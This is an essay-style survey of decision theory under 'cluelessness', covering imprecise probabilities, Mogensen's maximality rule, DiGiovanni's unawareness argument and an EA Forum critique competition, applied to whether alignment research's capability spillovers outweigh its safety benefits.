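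This is how incomparability differs from a tie. If Jane had a single probability of 0.5 and no sure benefit, the two options would be equally good, and a bonus of 0.01 would make the job better. With a range of probabilities, neither option is better even with a bonus ten times as large, and they aren't equally good either, so they are incomparable. Greaves makes the same distinction with Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. The ass should simply have picked one and could have done so without discomfort, while complex cluelessness seems to involve something more troubling.

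An option that can't be compared with one alternative can still be compared with others. The job with a sure benefit of 0.1 is better than the same job without it by exactly 0.1 at every value of p. It is therefore definitely better, even though the two ranges, −0.1 to +0.3 and −0.2 to +0.2, overlap. Similarly, a researcher who believes that faster AI is harmful can know that removing an avoidable spillover improves her project, even if she has no idea whether the project is better than doing nothing.

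### Mogensen's maximality rule

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers how someone with imprecise probabilities should choose. He defends the maximality rule as plausible:

A is better than B if, and only if, A has the higher expected value on every probability in the set

An act is permissible unless some other available act beats it in this way. Jane may therefore take or refuse the job if the sure benefit is 0.1, but she should take it if the benefit is 0.25. The rule is attractive mainly because it never creates a preference the evidence doesn't support.

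Mogensen's test case is a choice between two charities. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish. At the time, the evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The foundation looks far better on these figures, but they leave out effects on the long-term future, which are most of what matters if that future matters at all. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If even one reasonable probability assignment in the set implies that giving to the foundation raises that risk very slightly, its advantage can disappear. Someone who follows the maximality rule and cares only about doing the most good then has no reason to prefer it to Make-A-Wish.

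Mogensen briefly considers whether efforts aimed directly at the long-term future, such as raising awareness of the dangers of AI, would do better. He is sceptical, because the intended results lie too far ahead for anyone to check and people's intuitions about untested projects have a poor record. Capability spillovers are a further reason to doubt that technical alignment work would do better.

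He admits that he cannot prove a reasonable person's set of probabilities must be wide enough to include the ones his argument needs, and that this step rests largely on intuition. It is the weakest part of the argument, because the maximality rule gives a clear answer whenever the set is narrow enough. He claims only that we can't rule out the maximality rule, and he is even inclined to believe the usual recommendations about where to give. Greaves, who discusses the rule under another name, has a different complaint about it. If the rule simply permits both options, choosing between them should feel easy, as it should have for Buridan's ass between two identical bales of hay, but it feels hard.

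### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has single, exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

You know in advance that you will get both offers, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both would clearly be a mistake.

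Now suppose that your probability of rain, p, is anywhere from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which runs from +12.50 to −5. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which runs from −7.50 to +10. Each range includes zero, so the maximality rule permits you to refuse bet A and then bet B, which would leave you without the $5.

A research funder could make the same mistake. Suppose one grant does good only if AI progress turns out to be slow, another does good only if it turns out to be fast, and the two together are certain to help. A funder who rejects each in turn, because it is unclear whether that grant would help or harm, gives up a certain benefit.

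The obvious fix is to judge the two choices together. Elga objects that once bet A has been refused, refusing bet B has the same consequences as if bet A had never been offered, so it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should matter. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that he assumes too much about rationality and that people with imprecise probabilities can make sensible sequences of decisions. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against a more cautious rule, which ranks acts by their lowest expected value. The two-bet argument is therefore a stronger objection to the maximality rule than to imprecise probabilities in general.

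A 2026 forum post in the debate about AI shares Elga's paper, endorses its claim that probabilities should be exact, and dismisses DiGiovanni's argument for cluelessness on that ground. DiGiovanni's argument also appeals to possibilities nobody has thought of.

### Midpoints, vetoes and forecasts

A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that however widely we bound our probabilities, we will still have an average estimate, which will differ from one problem to another. If Jane uses the midpoint of her range, 0.5, any sure benefit makes the job worth taking.

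Elga thinks a rule based on midpoints defeats the purpose of having a range. If your probability that the next object is toothpaste runs from 10% to 80%, the rule values a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45. Someone who thinks the evidence can't support a probability of exactly 45% should find a price of exactly $45 just as suspicious. The midpoint also depends on the two ends of the range, which are usually its vaguest part. If Jane's range went from 0.4 to 0.7, the midpoint would be 0.55 and a sure benefit of 0.1 would only bring her to zero.

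Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, prefers to weigh the probabilities in the set instead of taking the middle of the set. He likens the set to a committee in which any single member can veto a comparison. Such a veto would be reasonable if we had no idea which members were more credible, but we usually have some idea. We may think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, yet find one of these much more plausible, and ignoring that information makes our decisions worse.

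He adds that a probability function in the set that barely responds to evidence can keep blocking a conclusion, whatever the evidence. Suppose your set for an unfamiliar coin includes one function that starts out as if it had already seen a million tails. After a thousand heads in a row, it still puts the chance of another head at about 0.1%. Other functions favor heads just as strongly, so the range of probabilities hardly shrinks.

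Evidence does narrow sets without such extreme members. If every function in Jane's set gave its starting estimate the weight of ten observed cases, 90 clear cases would shrink the width of her range from 0.2 to 0.02. But nobody has 90 clear cases of safety jobs that did or didn't speed up AI. People still disagree about human feedback training, the case with the most evidence.

Lewis's best evidence for single numbers is the record of political forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018, though he had looked into hardly any of the 27 countries. No country scheduled one, and his error score was 0.02, where 0 is perfect and an answer of 50% always scores 0.5. His average score over all his forecasts, on subjects he often knew little about, was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for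 the typical forecaster on the same questions. Someone with a wide enough range of probabilities would have declined good bets on many of these questions.

This record is a good reason to put numbers on parts of the spillover question. Forecasters could estimate how soon a company will adopt a published method, or whether a rival will release a similar model within six months, and later find out how well they did. The record gives weaker support for estimates of total consequences, because nobody has scored such an estimate for accuracy. Lewis answers that forecasters also have to reason beyond their data, for instance when deciding how much a rumour should change their minds. That is true, but they eventually learn whether they handled rumours well.

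### Difficulty and fragility

The philosopher Richard Chappell gives another defence of exact probabilities in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). He accepts that it can be extremely hard to tell which act is best, but denies that this makes a reasonable judgment impossible. We may have no procedure for finding the right probability, but our evidence could still support one probability better than any other. He also proposes that acts which look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run, and gives nuclear war as a case where nobody should be neutral.

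A critic in the comments imagines an opponent who considers the same facts and judges that nuclear war would be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would be more careful. The critic asks why anyone should trust Chappell's judgment over the opponent's. Chappell answers that we can ask this about any philosophical belief, including the belief that suffering is bad, and that at some point we have to judge the claims themselves.

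Even if his proposal were true, it would not settle much about alignment research. An instruction-following method looks good in the short run both because it prevents accidents and because it makes the assistant more capable. Under the proposal, the gain in capabilities therefore counts as a good sign, even though it is what critics worry about.

In his own account, Lewis keeps single probabilities and thinks we feel clueless because they are fragile, meaning that further thought or evidence would probably change them a good deal. A probability of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, because more thought won't change it. Jane might also have a probability of 0.5, but a month of interviews with DeepMind's staff could change it.

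Suppose the job has a sure benefit of 0.1, so that it is worth 0.1 to her now. She expects the interviews to move her probability to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. At 0.3 the job is worth 0.5, so she takes it. At 0.7 it is worth −0.3, so she declines it and gets 0. With the interviews she can therefore expect 0.25 on average, which is 0.15 more than the job is worth to her now. The interviews are thus worth 0.15 to her, more than the job itself. If they could only move her probability to 0.48 or 0.52, she would take the job in either case and the interviews would be worth nothing.

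On this view, Jane's mistake would be to stop thinking too early. Having a best guess would not be a mistake, and she should simply act on that guess if she had to decide within minutes or had already studied the question for a thousand years.

### What each view implies for the estimates of spillover

The earlier estimate for the whole safety field shows how much turns on this disagreement. Depending on how much safety researchers advance capabilities, the harm from spillovers could be 0.1, 1 or 10 times the benefit of the work. Suppose someone gives these three cases probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%:

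expected harm = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.73

The work's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by 0.27. But if the worst case has a probability of 10% instead of 5%, and the mildest case has a probability of 75%, the expected harm is 1.225 and exceeds the expected benefit by 0.225.

Someone who accepts single probabilities picks the most plausible weights and gets an answer. Lewis would call that answer fragile and recommend studying the worst case, since a change of five percentage points reverses the sign. Someone with imprecise probabilities who can't choose between 5% and 10% gets a range from −0.225 to +0.27. Under the maximality rule, doing the work and not doing it are then incomparable. Both views agree on which number matters most, though they reach different conclusions.

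Rough numbers don't always lead to cluelessness. Even if the forum commenter's final ratio of harm to benefit, about 0.01, is up to fifty times too low, the true ratio is at most 0.5, and safety work does more good than harm under every probability in the set. Similarly, Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI, but neither put the figure above 16 weeks. If they had agreed that human feedback training produced safety gains worth at least 20 weeks, they would also have agreed that its net effect was good, despite disagreeing about the speed-up.

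These estimates concern catastrophe, and we can have a clear answer about catastrophe without having one about the whole future. Suppose the project that raised S, the chance of survival in Forethought's model, from 0.80 to 0.81 also affects F, the value of the future if we survive. If F could end up anywhere from 0.098 to 0.102 instead of staying at 0.1, the future as a whole could be slightly worse or slightly better. With a single best guess of 0.1 for F, the project is a small improvement. With the full range, it is incomparable with doing nothing under the maximality rule, even though it makes catastrophe less likely.

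## Considerations no one has thought of yet

Mogensen could not prove that a reasonable person's set of probabilities must be wide enough to block the usual comparisons. DiGiovanni offers a reason it should be, which he calls unawareness. Many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and we picture many others only vaguely. He set out the argument in a series of forum posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026.

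A gambler who rolls a die knows the six possible results and what each one pays, but not which will come up. Someone who asks how good the future would be if a misaligned AI took over knows less. The AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave 1% of it to people, and these futures differ enormously in value. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill reply that this is just another case of missing information, and that we can still act on the information we have. DiGiovanni answers that the gambler at least knows what each outcome is worth. We would have to invent a value for "a misaligned AI takes over", because we can't describe the futures it includes.

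### The three premises

The argument is about preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of consequences. It has three premises:

1. **Normative.** To prefer action A to action B on these grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual.** If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no good argument for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same.
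3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

We therefore have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, so there is no impartial reason for the researcher to publish the instruction-following method or for her critics to want her to stop.

The normative premise doesn't require her to know what her idealised self would conclude, only to have better reason to expect one conclusion than the opposite. A rule of thumb such as "help people understand dangerous technology" is not enough by itself, because she would also need a reason to think that following it tends to improve total consequences.

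In the conceptual premise, DiGiovanni rejects both exact expected values and the weaker idea that we should always form a best guess about which action is better. He says the argument doesn't depend on representing beliefs as sets of probabilities. He admits he is somewhat confused about the normative premise and about whether we must form best guesses, and he expects new criticism to be most useful on these two points.

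How we should evaluate projects depends on which premise is wrong. Someone who thinks we may ignore effects we are clueless about should arguably favour projects with near-term benefits. Someone who thinks we should always form a best guess has to include every far-fetched consideration in it. Neither view supports the common practice of listing a project's likely effects on AI risk and ignoring the far-fetched ones.

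### A record of reversals

DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly with history. People who try to do good on the largest scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that seemed to make a good project bad, so he argues that we should expect more such discoveries. For example, early warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe seemed clearly beneficial, but they may have contributed to the founding of companies that set out to build such AI. They may also have put ideas about misbehaving AI into the text that models learn from.

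He gives several other examples. Persuading people to eat less beef seems good for animals, but it could harm more of them if people switch to chicken, because it takes many more chickens than cows to supply the same amount of meat. Faster technological progress has long been good for people, but it looks bad if its main effect now is to speed up AI. In 2024, some people who were worried about AI risk became more supportive of a national American AI project to beat China. If China was unlikely to win anyway, the project's main effect might be to make it easier for a small group to seize power.

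In the question-and-answer thread *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), Ben West doubts that these examples show unawareness. In 2011, Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology. West recalls someone saying at a 2015 conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, was doing net harm in this way. So people knew about the risk, though they may have misjudged its size. West also thinks the discoveries have slowed and that recent debates mostly refine ideas from 2016.

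DiGiovanni replies that people knew about such risks only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't pictured the particular ways things could go wrong. He counts this as unawareness too. That is consistent with his definition, but it makes the record hard to challenge, since almost any misjudged risk could count as unawareness. The AI example also isn't a confirmed reversal, because nobody has shown that the warnings did more harm than good. Christiano and Habryka didn't settle that question for human feedback training either.

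Another participant thinks this movement is too young to look to for examples, and suggests the invention of gunpowder instead. The alchemists wanted to prolong life and could hardly have imagined modern war. Greaves and MacAskill give a similar example of a medieval altruist who might have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the value of science. West finds such cases less compelling than they first appear, partly because research on how long historical effects persist generally finds those effects weaker than people imagine. But he agrees that a lack of recent reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

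### One safety project and four futures

*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies the argument to work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong aims. The model has four possible futures:

- **Rogue AI:** AI systems take power from people, make their own values permanent and spread into space.
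- **Benevolent humans:** relatively well-meaning people do the same with their values.
- **Malevolent humans:** relatively ill-meaning people do so.
- **Other:** everything else, including wars that destroy civilisation and possibilities nobody has thought of.

The project changes how likely each future is, but not how good it is. If Δp is the change in a future's probability and V is that future's value, then:

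value of the project = Δp(rogue) × V(rogue) + Δp(benevolent) × V(benevolent) + Δp(malevolent) × V(malevolent) + Δp(other) × V(other)

Exactly one of the four futures will happen, so the four changes in probability must add up to zero. DiGiovanni gives a range for each of the other quantities:

| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
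| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the total zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, because nobody has good grounds for narrower ranges. Different values within these ranges can make the project look good or bad. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers differ only in the value of benevolent human rule, and the last two only in how the project changes the probabilities.

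| | Benevolent rule is very good | Benevolent rule is less good | Project lowers the risk of rogue AI | Project raises the risk of rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δp(rogue) | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Δp(benevolent) | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Δp(malevolent) | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Δp(other) | +0.009 | +0.009 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| V(rogue) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
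| V(benevolent) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| V(malevolent) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| V(other) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Value of the project** | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** | **+0.0005** | **−0.0045** |

If benevolent human rule has a value of 2.0, the project gains 0.020 by making it more likely, loses 0.014 by making rule by rogue AI less likely, and loses 0.0002 by slightly raising the chance of malevolent rule, for a total of +0.0058. If benevolent rule has a value of only 0.2, the gain is 0.002 and the total is −0.0122.

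The project becomes harmful once benevolent human rule is worth less than 1.42, which is still about twice the 0.7 assigned to rule by rogue AI. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, and almost all the rest goes to other futures worth nothing. The result also depends heavily on the 0.7. If a future run by rogue AI is worth nothing instead, the total is +0.0018 even when benevolent rule is worth only 0.2.

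The last two columns use the same values for the futures, but the project lowers the risk of rogue AI by half a percentage point in the first of them and raises it by half a point in the second. The extra probability of rogue AI comes from the other futures, which are worth 0.5 here, so the total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

### Where capability spillovers enter

Comparing total consequences requires two judgements, one about value and one about steering, which DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness and implementation robustness. A project has outcome robustness if pushing the future in the intended direction would be good, and implementation robustness if the project does push it that way, without side effects that matter more. Lowering the value of benevolent rule from 2.0 to 0.2 removes the project's outcome robustness, which would be just as much of a problem for a project with no capability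 spillovers.

Capability spillovers from alignment research affect implementation robustness, because faster AI development changes how likely each future is. Someone who asks only about catastrophe therefore has to account for changes in these probabilities, but not for changes in the value of benevolent rule. For example, the project cuts the risk of rogue AI by two percentage points whether benevolent rule is worth 2.0 or 0.2.

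They do have to decide which catastrophes count. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, the project always lowers the risk of rogue AI by 0.2 points. The project is worth +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but about −0.0003 if most of it goes to other futures, which are worth −0.2 in this example. Those futures might include a war fought with new weapons, which DiGiovanni suggests a project could make more likely by affecting the race to build AI. A researcher who counts only rogue AI would still call the project a success, but one who wants to prevent human extinction might not.

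The earlier estimates of spillover help with this narrower question. Suppose the project's safety benefit is the half-point cut in the risk of rogue AI. Spillovers alone would have to add a full point of risk, twice the benefit, to turn that cut into a half-point rise. If they added only a tenth as much risk as the project removed, which is the forum commenter's middling estimate, the project would still lower the risk by 0.45 points. But DiGiovanni also worries that control research might make companies complacent, or attract people who would otherwise have reduced the risk more effectively, so the project could be harmful even if its spillovers are small.

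Much smaller spillovers can make the future as a whole worse, even if the project still makes rogue AI less likely. Suppose they cancel two-fifths of the safety benefit, so that the project lowers the risk of rogue AI by 0.3 points instead of 0.5, and the lost 0.2 points come out of the probability of the other futures. With the values in the last two columns, the project's total is then −0.0005, a slight loss.

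### Whether unknown effects cancel

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It published selected entries for discussion from 17 to 23 August (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). Some entries develop older replies, the simplest being that unknown effects cancel out.

MacAskill thinks that unknown effects such as changes in who is born balance out, as Greaves does in cases of simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is different from knowing that they balance. Suppose an alignment researcher discovers that safeguards can make companies complacent. This might be a sign that harmful side effects are common, or that critics have now found most of them. Either way, she has no reason to think the remaining effects still balance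 exactly.

Another commenter, Robi Rahman, thinks this is good news, because if a discovery shows which way an estimate was wrong, we can correct the estimate and act on the new one. DiGiovanni replies that discoveries give us reasons to adjust our estimates in several directions, and that the overall adjustment is unclear.

Robert Jones pressed the point with a coin puzzle in questions he posted for Claude in the *AMA* thread. An urn holds coins with a grey side and a black side. For every coin that lands grey with probability x, there is another that lands grey with probability 1 − x. Individual coins may be biased, but if someone draws one at random and tosses it, the probability of grey is exactly 1/2. DiGiovanni accepts this. Jones asked why unknown effects should be different when nobody has a particular reason to expect them to lean one way.

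DiGiovanni answered that we can have general reasons to doubt the symmetry, such as biases in how we come up with ideas, without knowing any of the unknown effects. The exchange ends with Jones asking whether the effects would cancel if we set those reasons aside, and whether such reasons justify only a limited range of estimates. The second question could matter a great deal, because if the range is limited, a large enough known benefit can outweigh the unknown effects, just as a sure benefit of 0.25 was enough for Jane to take the job at DeepMind.

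The urn also shows that a discovery can break a symmetry that we were right to assume. If every bias is equally common and the first toss lands grey, the probability that the same coin lands grey again rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although 1/2 was correct before the toss. We can calculate the new probability because we know how the urn was filled, but nobody knows how the undiscovered effects of alignment research relate to the ones already found. DiGiovanni thinks we should therefore suspend judgment, while his critics think we should make a best guess.

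### Whether known considerations are a fair sample

A related reply is that the considerations we know about are our best evidence about the ones we don't. If most known considerations favour alignment research, most unknown ones probably do too.

DiGiovanni objects that we don't discover considerations at random. People who like to act may more easily think of reasons why a project would help, and people who fear blame may more easily think of ways it could backfire. What we happen to read and whom we talk to also affect which considerations we discover.

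Suppose researchers know of seven equally important considerations in favour of a project and three against it. If they are twice as likely to notice a favourable consideration, the ratio of favourable to unfavourable considerations in the full list would be seven to six, and the project would still look good. If they are three times as likely, the ratio would be seven to nine, and the project would look bad. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the bias, which nobody has measured. Researchers might also be more likely to notice unfavourable considerations, and so miss benefits.

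Some people defend extrapolation by arguing that an altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen the next two centuries but might have guessed, mostly correctly, that peace and careful reflection would help. DiGiovanni thinks this worked because familiar social forces still shaped human lives in those centuries, whereas the far future might depend on superintelligent AI or contact with other civilisations. He also points to factory farming, which grew during the same period and looks like a disaster once we count the harm to animals.

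Lewis argues that our guesses about total consequences are better than chance, citing the success of political forecasters. DiGiovanni gives him much the same answer. He accepts forecasting records as weak evidence, but says we don't know how to weigh them against the reasons to distrust our guesses on this scale.

### Unawareness as limited computation

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, an entry shortlisted by the competition's judges (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026), West argues that people often have all the relevant facts but haven't worked out what follows from them. Someone might know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that chickens yield far less meat than cows, without connecting the two facts. West thinks we can estimate how much our minds are likely to change with more thought, and stop when the estimate is small.

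Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another. Let R be the expected total of the squared changes that further thought would make to it. If we can't predict the direction of those changes, a standard result in probability theory gives:

P(further thought reverses the sign) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v² ÷ R)

When R is 1, the probability of a reversal is at most 50% if v is 1 and at most 10% if v is 3. West proposes estimating R from how much earlier thinking changed the estimate, assuming that people tend to consider the most important points first.

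Chess programs do something similar. The leading program, Stockfish, searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In one of West's examples, its choice changed in the sixteenth and eighteenth rounds of the search, and it settled on a move after the twentieth. Like a person with all the relevant facts, the program needs only time to find the best move.

DiGiovanni has answered a similar objection, that exact expected values remain the right standard even though our minds are limited. He says we need a standard for thinkers in our actual position, for whom those values aren't well defined. West's formula also needs a figure for R, and past changes of mind are a poor guide to R if the next discovery is of an entirely new kind. Chess programs never face discoveries of that kind. West concedes that R might be large and that a best guess might rest on poor information. If he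 is right that new considerations have become rarer, his method favours continuing to act on best guesses. DiGiovanni could reply that they are rarer only because we have used up the ones that people like us find easy to think of.

### Ordinary choices

Nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, so if unawareness stops us from comparing actions, it might seem to stop us from choosing lunch too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that we face the same kinds of ignorance in ordinary decisions and aren't clueless about those.

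DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. We understand sandwiches well, and people have eaten a great many without surprises, so we can compare our options without arbitrary assumptions. But when we compare total consequences, he says, the result changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, as it did in the model of the four futures.

Another shortlisted entry uses a series of cases to test where we stop being justified in choosing one action over another. The first is a button that would certainly and instantly end humanity, and the question is whether anyone who thinks extinction is bad could be justified in refusing to press it. Later cases move gradually towards real decisions. Stopping a superintelligent AI that wants to kill everyone seems almost as clearly good, although people who survived a failed attempt by the AI might become more careful. Persuading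 a government to take nuclear war more seriously is much less clearly good, because it might alarm a rival. Anyone who accepts that the early choices are justified has to say where the justification runs out, and why every real choice lies beyond that point.

The entry doesn't claim to have found a real choice that escapes the argument. DiGiovanni says only that we are "probably" clueless about every pair of actions now, and that much better evidence and theories might change this. So the disagreement about where the line falls remains open.

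Whether alignment research makes catastrophe more or less likely is closer to an ordinary question than whether it makes the whole future better or worse, because it involves fewer steps and a shorter period. But DiGiovanni extends his doubts to the development of superintelligence, which nobody has experienced either. We can learn from experience how quickly companies adopt a training method, but not how a superintelligent system would respond to it.

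### Reasons without a full estimate

An entry that was not shortlisted argues that we don't need to add up all the consequences. We can instead find a reason for an action, look for an equally weighty reason against it, and prefer the action if we find none. Similarly, we expect the sun to rise tomorrow because of known physics, even though we can't rule out a catastrophe no astronomer has imagined. On this view, unknown considerations should make us less confident but needn't take away our reason to act.

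DiGiovanni agrees that we can have reasons for and against an action, but says what matters is whether they favour it on balance. He thinks there are strong reasons on both sides that we can't weigh against each other. Even if we ignored everything nobody has thought of, we would have only a coarse idea of the futures we can name. He still considers theories of choice built on reasons a promising source of a better standard.

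The reply that we can ignore unknown considerations supports the case for alignment research less than it supports the case for many other causes. An alignment researcher would still have to weigh a definite reason on each side, since her method prevents accidents and also speeds up AI.

Toby Crisford's shortlisted entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, goes further and defends a practical bias towards simple, well-supported arguments. He imagines a gambler with no memories who has seen 99 of the 100 balls in a box, all of them red. If the gambler assumes that simple patterns are more likely, the last ball is almost certainly red. If the gambler instead assumes that every arrangement of colours is equally likely, the probability is still 50%, and looking at more balls could never change it. Crisford thinks the gambler may reasonably adopt the assumption that makes learning possible. Crisford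 would similarly assume from the start that most actions have modest effects, so a speculative argument about a tiny chance of an enormous effect would hardly change his estimate of an action's effects.

DiGiovanni rejected an earlier defence of simple arguments because the many complicated effects might together matter a great deal. Crisford thinks his version may escape this objection, since he discounts arguments that depend on very uncertain numbers, however few steps they have. But his rule would also discount many arguments for alignment research, because the case for a single project often rests on a small chance of preventing an enormous disaster, and the size of that chance is very uncertain. The rule would therefore support bed nets more clearly than most technical work on AI safety.

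### The competition's results

PhilEvents' *CFP* (call for papers) advertised prizes of $1,000 to $2,500 for the best essays and up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with some of the argument's main points. On 29 August, Aldred and Tremlett announced that the contest had received 76 essays and that the judges had decided not to award the large prize, which remains open. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. All three had already worked on arguments of this kind, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

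An entrant called Impartial Partially shared second place for a defence of bracketing, which means choosing by the effects we aren't clueless about. Magnus Vinding, who also won second prize, proposed letting us prefer one action to another by degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges of expected value by half the sum of their widths. Jane's job with a sure benefit of 0.1 has a range from −0.1 to +0.3, and staying away is worth exactly 0, so the degree of preference for the job is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. With a sure benefit of 0.25 it is 1.25, and any figure above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap. Clifton found the idea interesting, but thought the edges of our real ranges were too vague to calculate such figures.

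Elliott Thornley showed that we can still have reason to prefer some options to others even if we accept ranges of probabilities. Suppose a researcher considers two probability functions reasonable. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second. Leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Taking a year off is worth 4 under both. Neither staying nor leaving is better than the year off under both functions, but tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5 under each, so she should prefer the coin toss to the year off.

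Thornley suggested ruling out options like the year off and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one reasonable probability function. Clifton liked the argument but was not persuaded to act on it. He pointed out that staying at the company might be best under one function and terrible under another, and he would rather decide based on other moral views than rely on such weak support.

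## Formal rules for choosing when the sign is unknown

Thornley and Clifton disagreed about how to choose when no option is best under every reasonable set of probabilities. Decision theorists have several rules for this, and people who accept the same evidence can reach different decisions by using different rules.

### One choice and seven rules

Suppose the researcher with the instruction-following method can publish it in full, share it with a few trusted groups, or abstain from releasing it. Let p be the probability that capability spillovers dominate, so that wide use of the method does more harm than good. Her evidence doesn't support a single value, but she is confident that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The values below are illustrative, with abstaining set to zero.

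| Option | Value if spillovers don't dominate | Value if they do | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | +10 | −10 | 10 − 20p | −4 to +4 |
| Limited sharing | +4 | −2 | 4 − 6p | −0.2 to +2.2 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she knew p, the choice would be easy. Publishing is best when p is below about 0.43, limited sharing between 0.43 and 0.67, and abstaining above 0.67. Her range for p includes values in all three intervals.

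| Rule | Publish | Limited sharing | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No option always beats it | No option always beats it | No option always beats it | Any |
| E-admissibility | Best if p is below 0.43 | Best from 0.43 to 0.67 | Best above 0.67 | Any |
| Highest worst expected value | −4 | −0.2 | 0 | Abstain |
| Highest best expected value | +4 | +2.2 | 0 | Publish |
| Midpoint of the range, p = 0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0 | Limited sharing |
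| Equal weight on best and worst | 0 | +1 | 0 | Limited sharing |
| Smallest maximum regret | 4 | 1.8 | 4 | Limited sharing |

### Rules that can permit several options

Under maximality, the rule Mogensen defends, she may choose any option, because no option beats another at every value of p. For example, limited sharing beats abstaining by 2.2 when p is 0.3 but loses to it by 0.2 when p is 0.7.

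E-admissibility assumes that a choice should make sense from at least one precise point of view, so it permits any option that has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set, and no others. The two rules permit the same options here, but they would differ if leaks made limited sharing worth only +2 or −3. The expected value of limited sharing would then be 2 − 5p, which runs from +0.5 to −1.5. Maximality would still permit limited sharing because neither publishing nor abstaining is better at every p. E-admissibility would rule it out because at least one of them is better at each p.

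Maximality can permit an option that is worse than a random choice between other options. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives this as a reason to prefer the stricter rule, the same reason that Thornley's coin toss illustrates. Here, publishing with probability one in four and otherwise abstaining beats the leaky form of limited sharing by half a unit, whatever p is.

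But E-admissibility can exclude options that look like sensible compromises. Troffaes considers six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximality permits four of them. E-admissibility excludes one of those four, a bet that pays the same amount however the coin lands and has the highest worst-case expected value of the six. A cautious person might well want that bet, just as Thornley's researcher might want her year off.

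The usual complaint about both rules is that they permit too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Williamson considers imprecise probabilities flawed because incomparable options lead to paralysis. The entry replies that one reason for using imprecise probabilities was to represent incomparable options. That defends imprecise probabilities as a description of belief, but the researcher still has to decide what to do. Both rules do respond sensibly to evidence, since narrowing the set of probabilities never adds to the permitted options. If she learned that p was between 0.3 and 0.4, both would require her to publish.

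### Rules that select one option

The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin, ranks options by their lowest expected value. Troffaes compares it to a game against nature, in which nature picks whichever probability is worst for us. Here the rule selects abstaining, which avoids a possible expected loss of 0.2 but gives up a possible expected gain of 2.2. The result also depends on the exact upper limit of p, even though the range is vague. If p could be no higher than 0.65, limited sharing would be worth at least 0.1 and the rule would select it.

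A deeper problem is that the rule can be swayed by things the researcher can't affect. Suppose spillovers dominate mainly when AI progress is fast, and that fast progress also brings medical advances worth 20 units, whatever she does. Adding 20p to every option leaves the differences between them unchanged:

- Publishing is now worth exactly 10.
- Limited sharing is worth 4 + 14p, which is at least 8.2.
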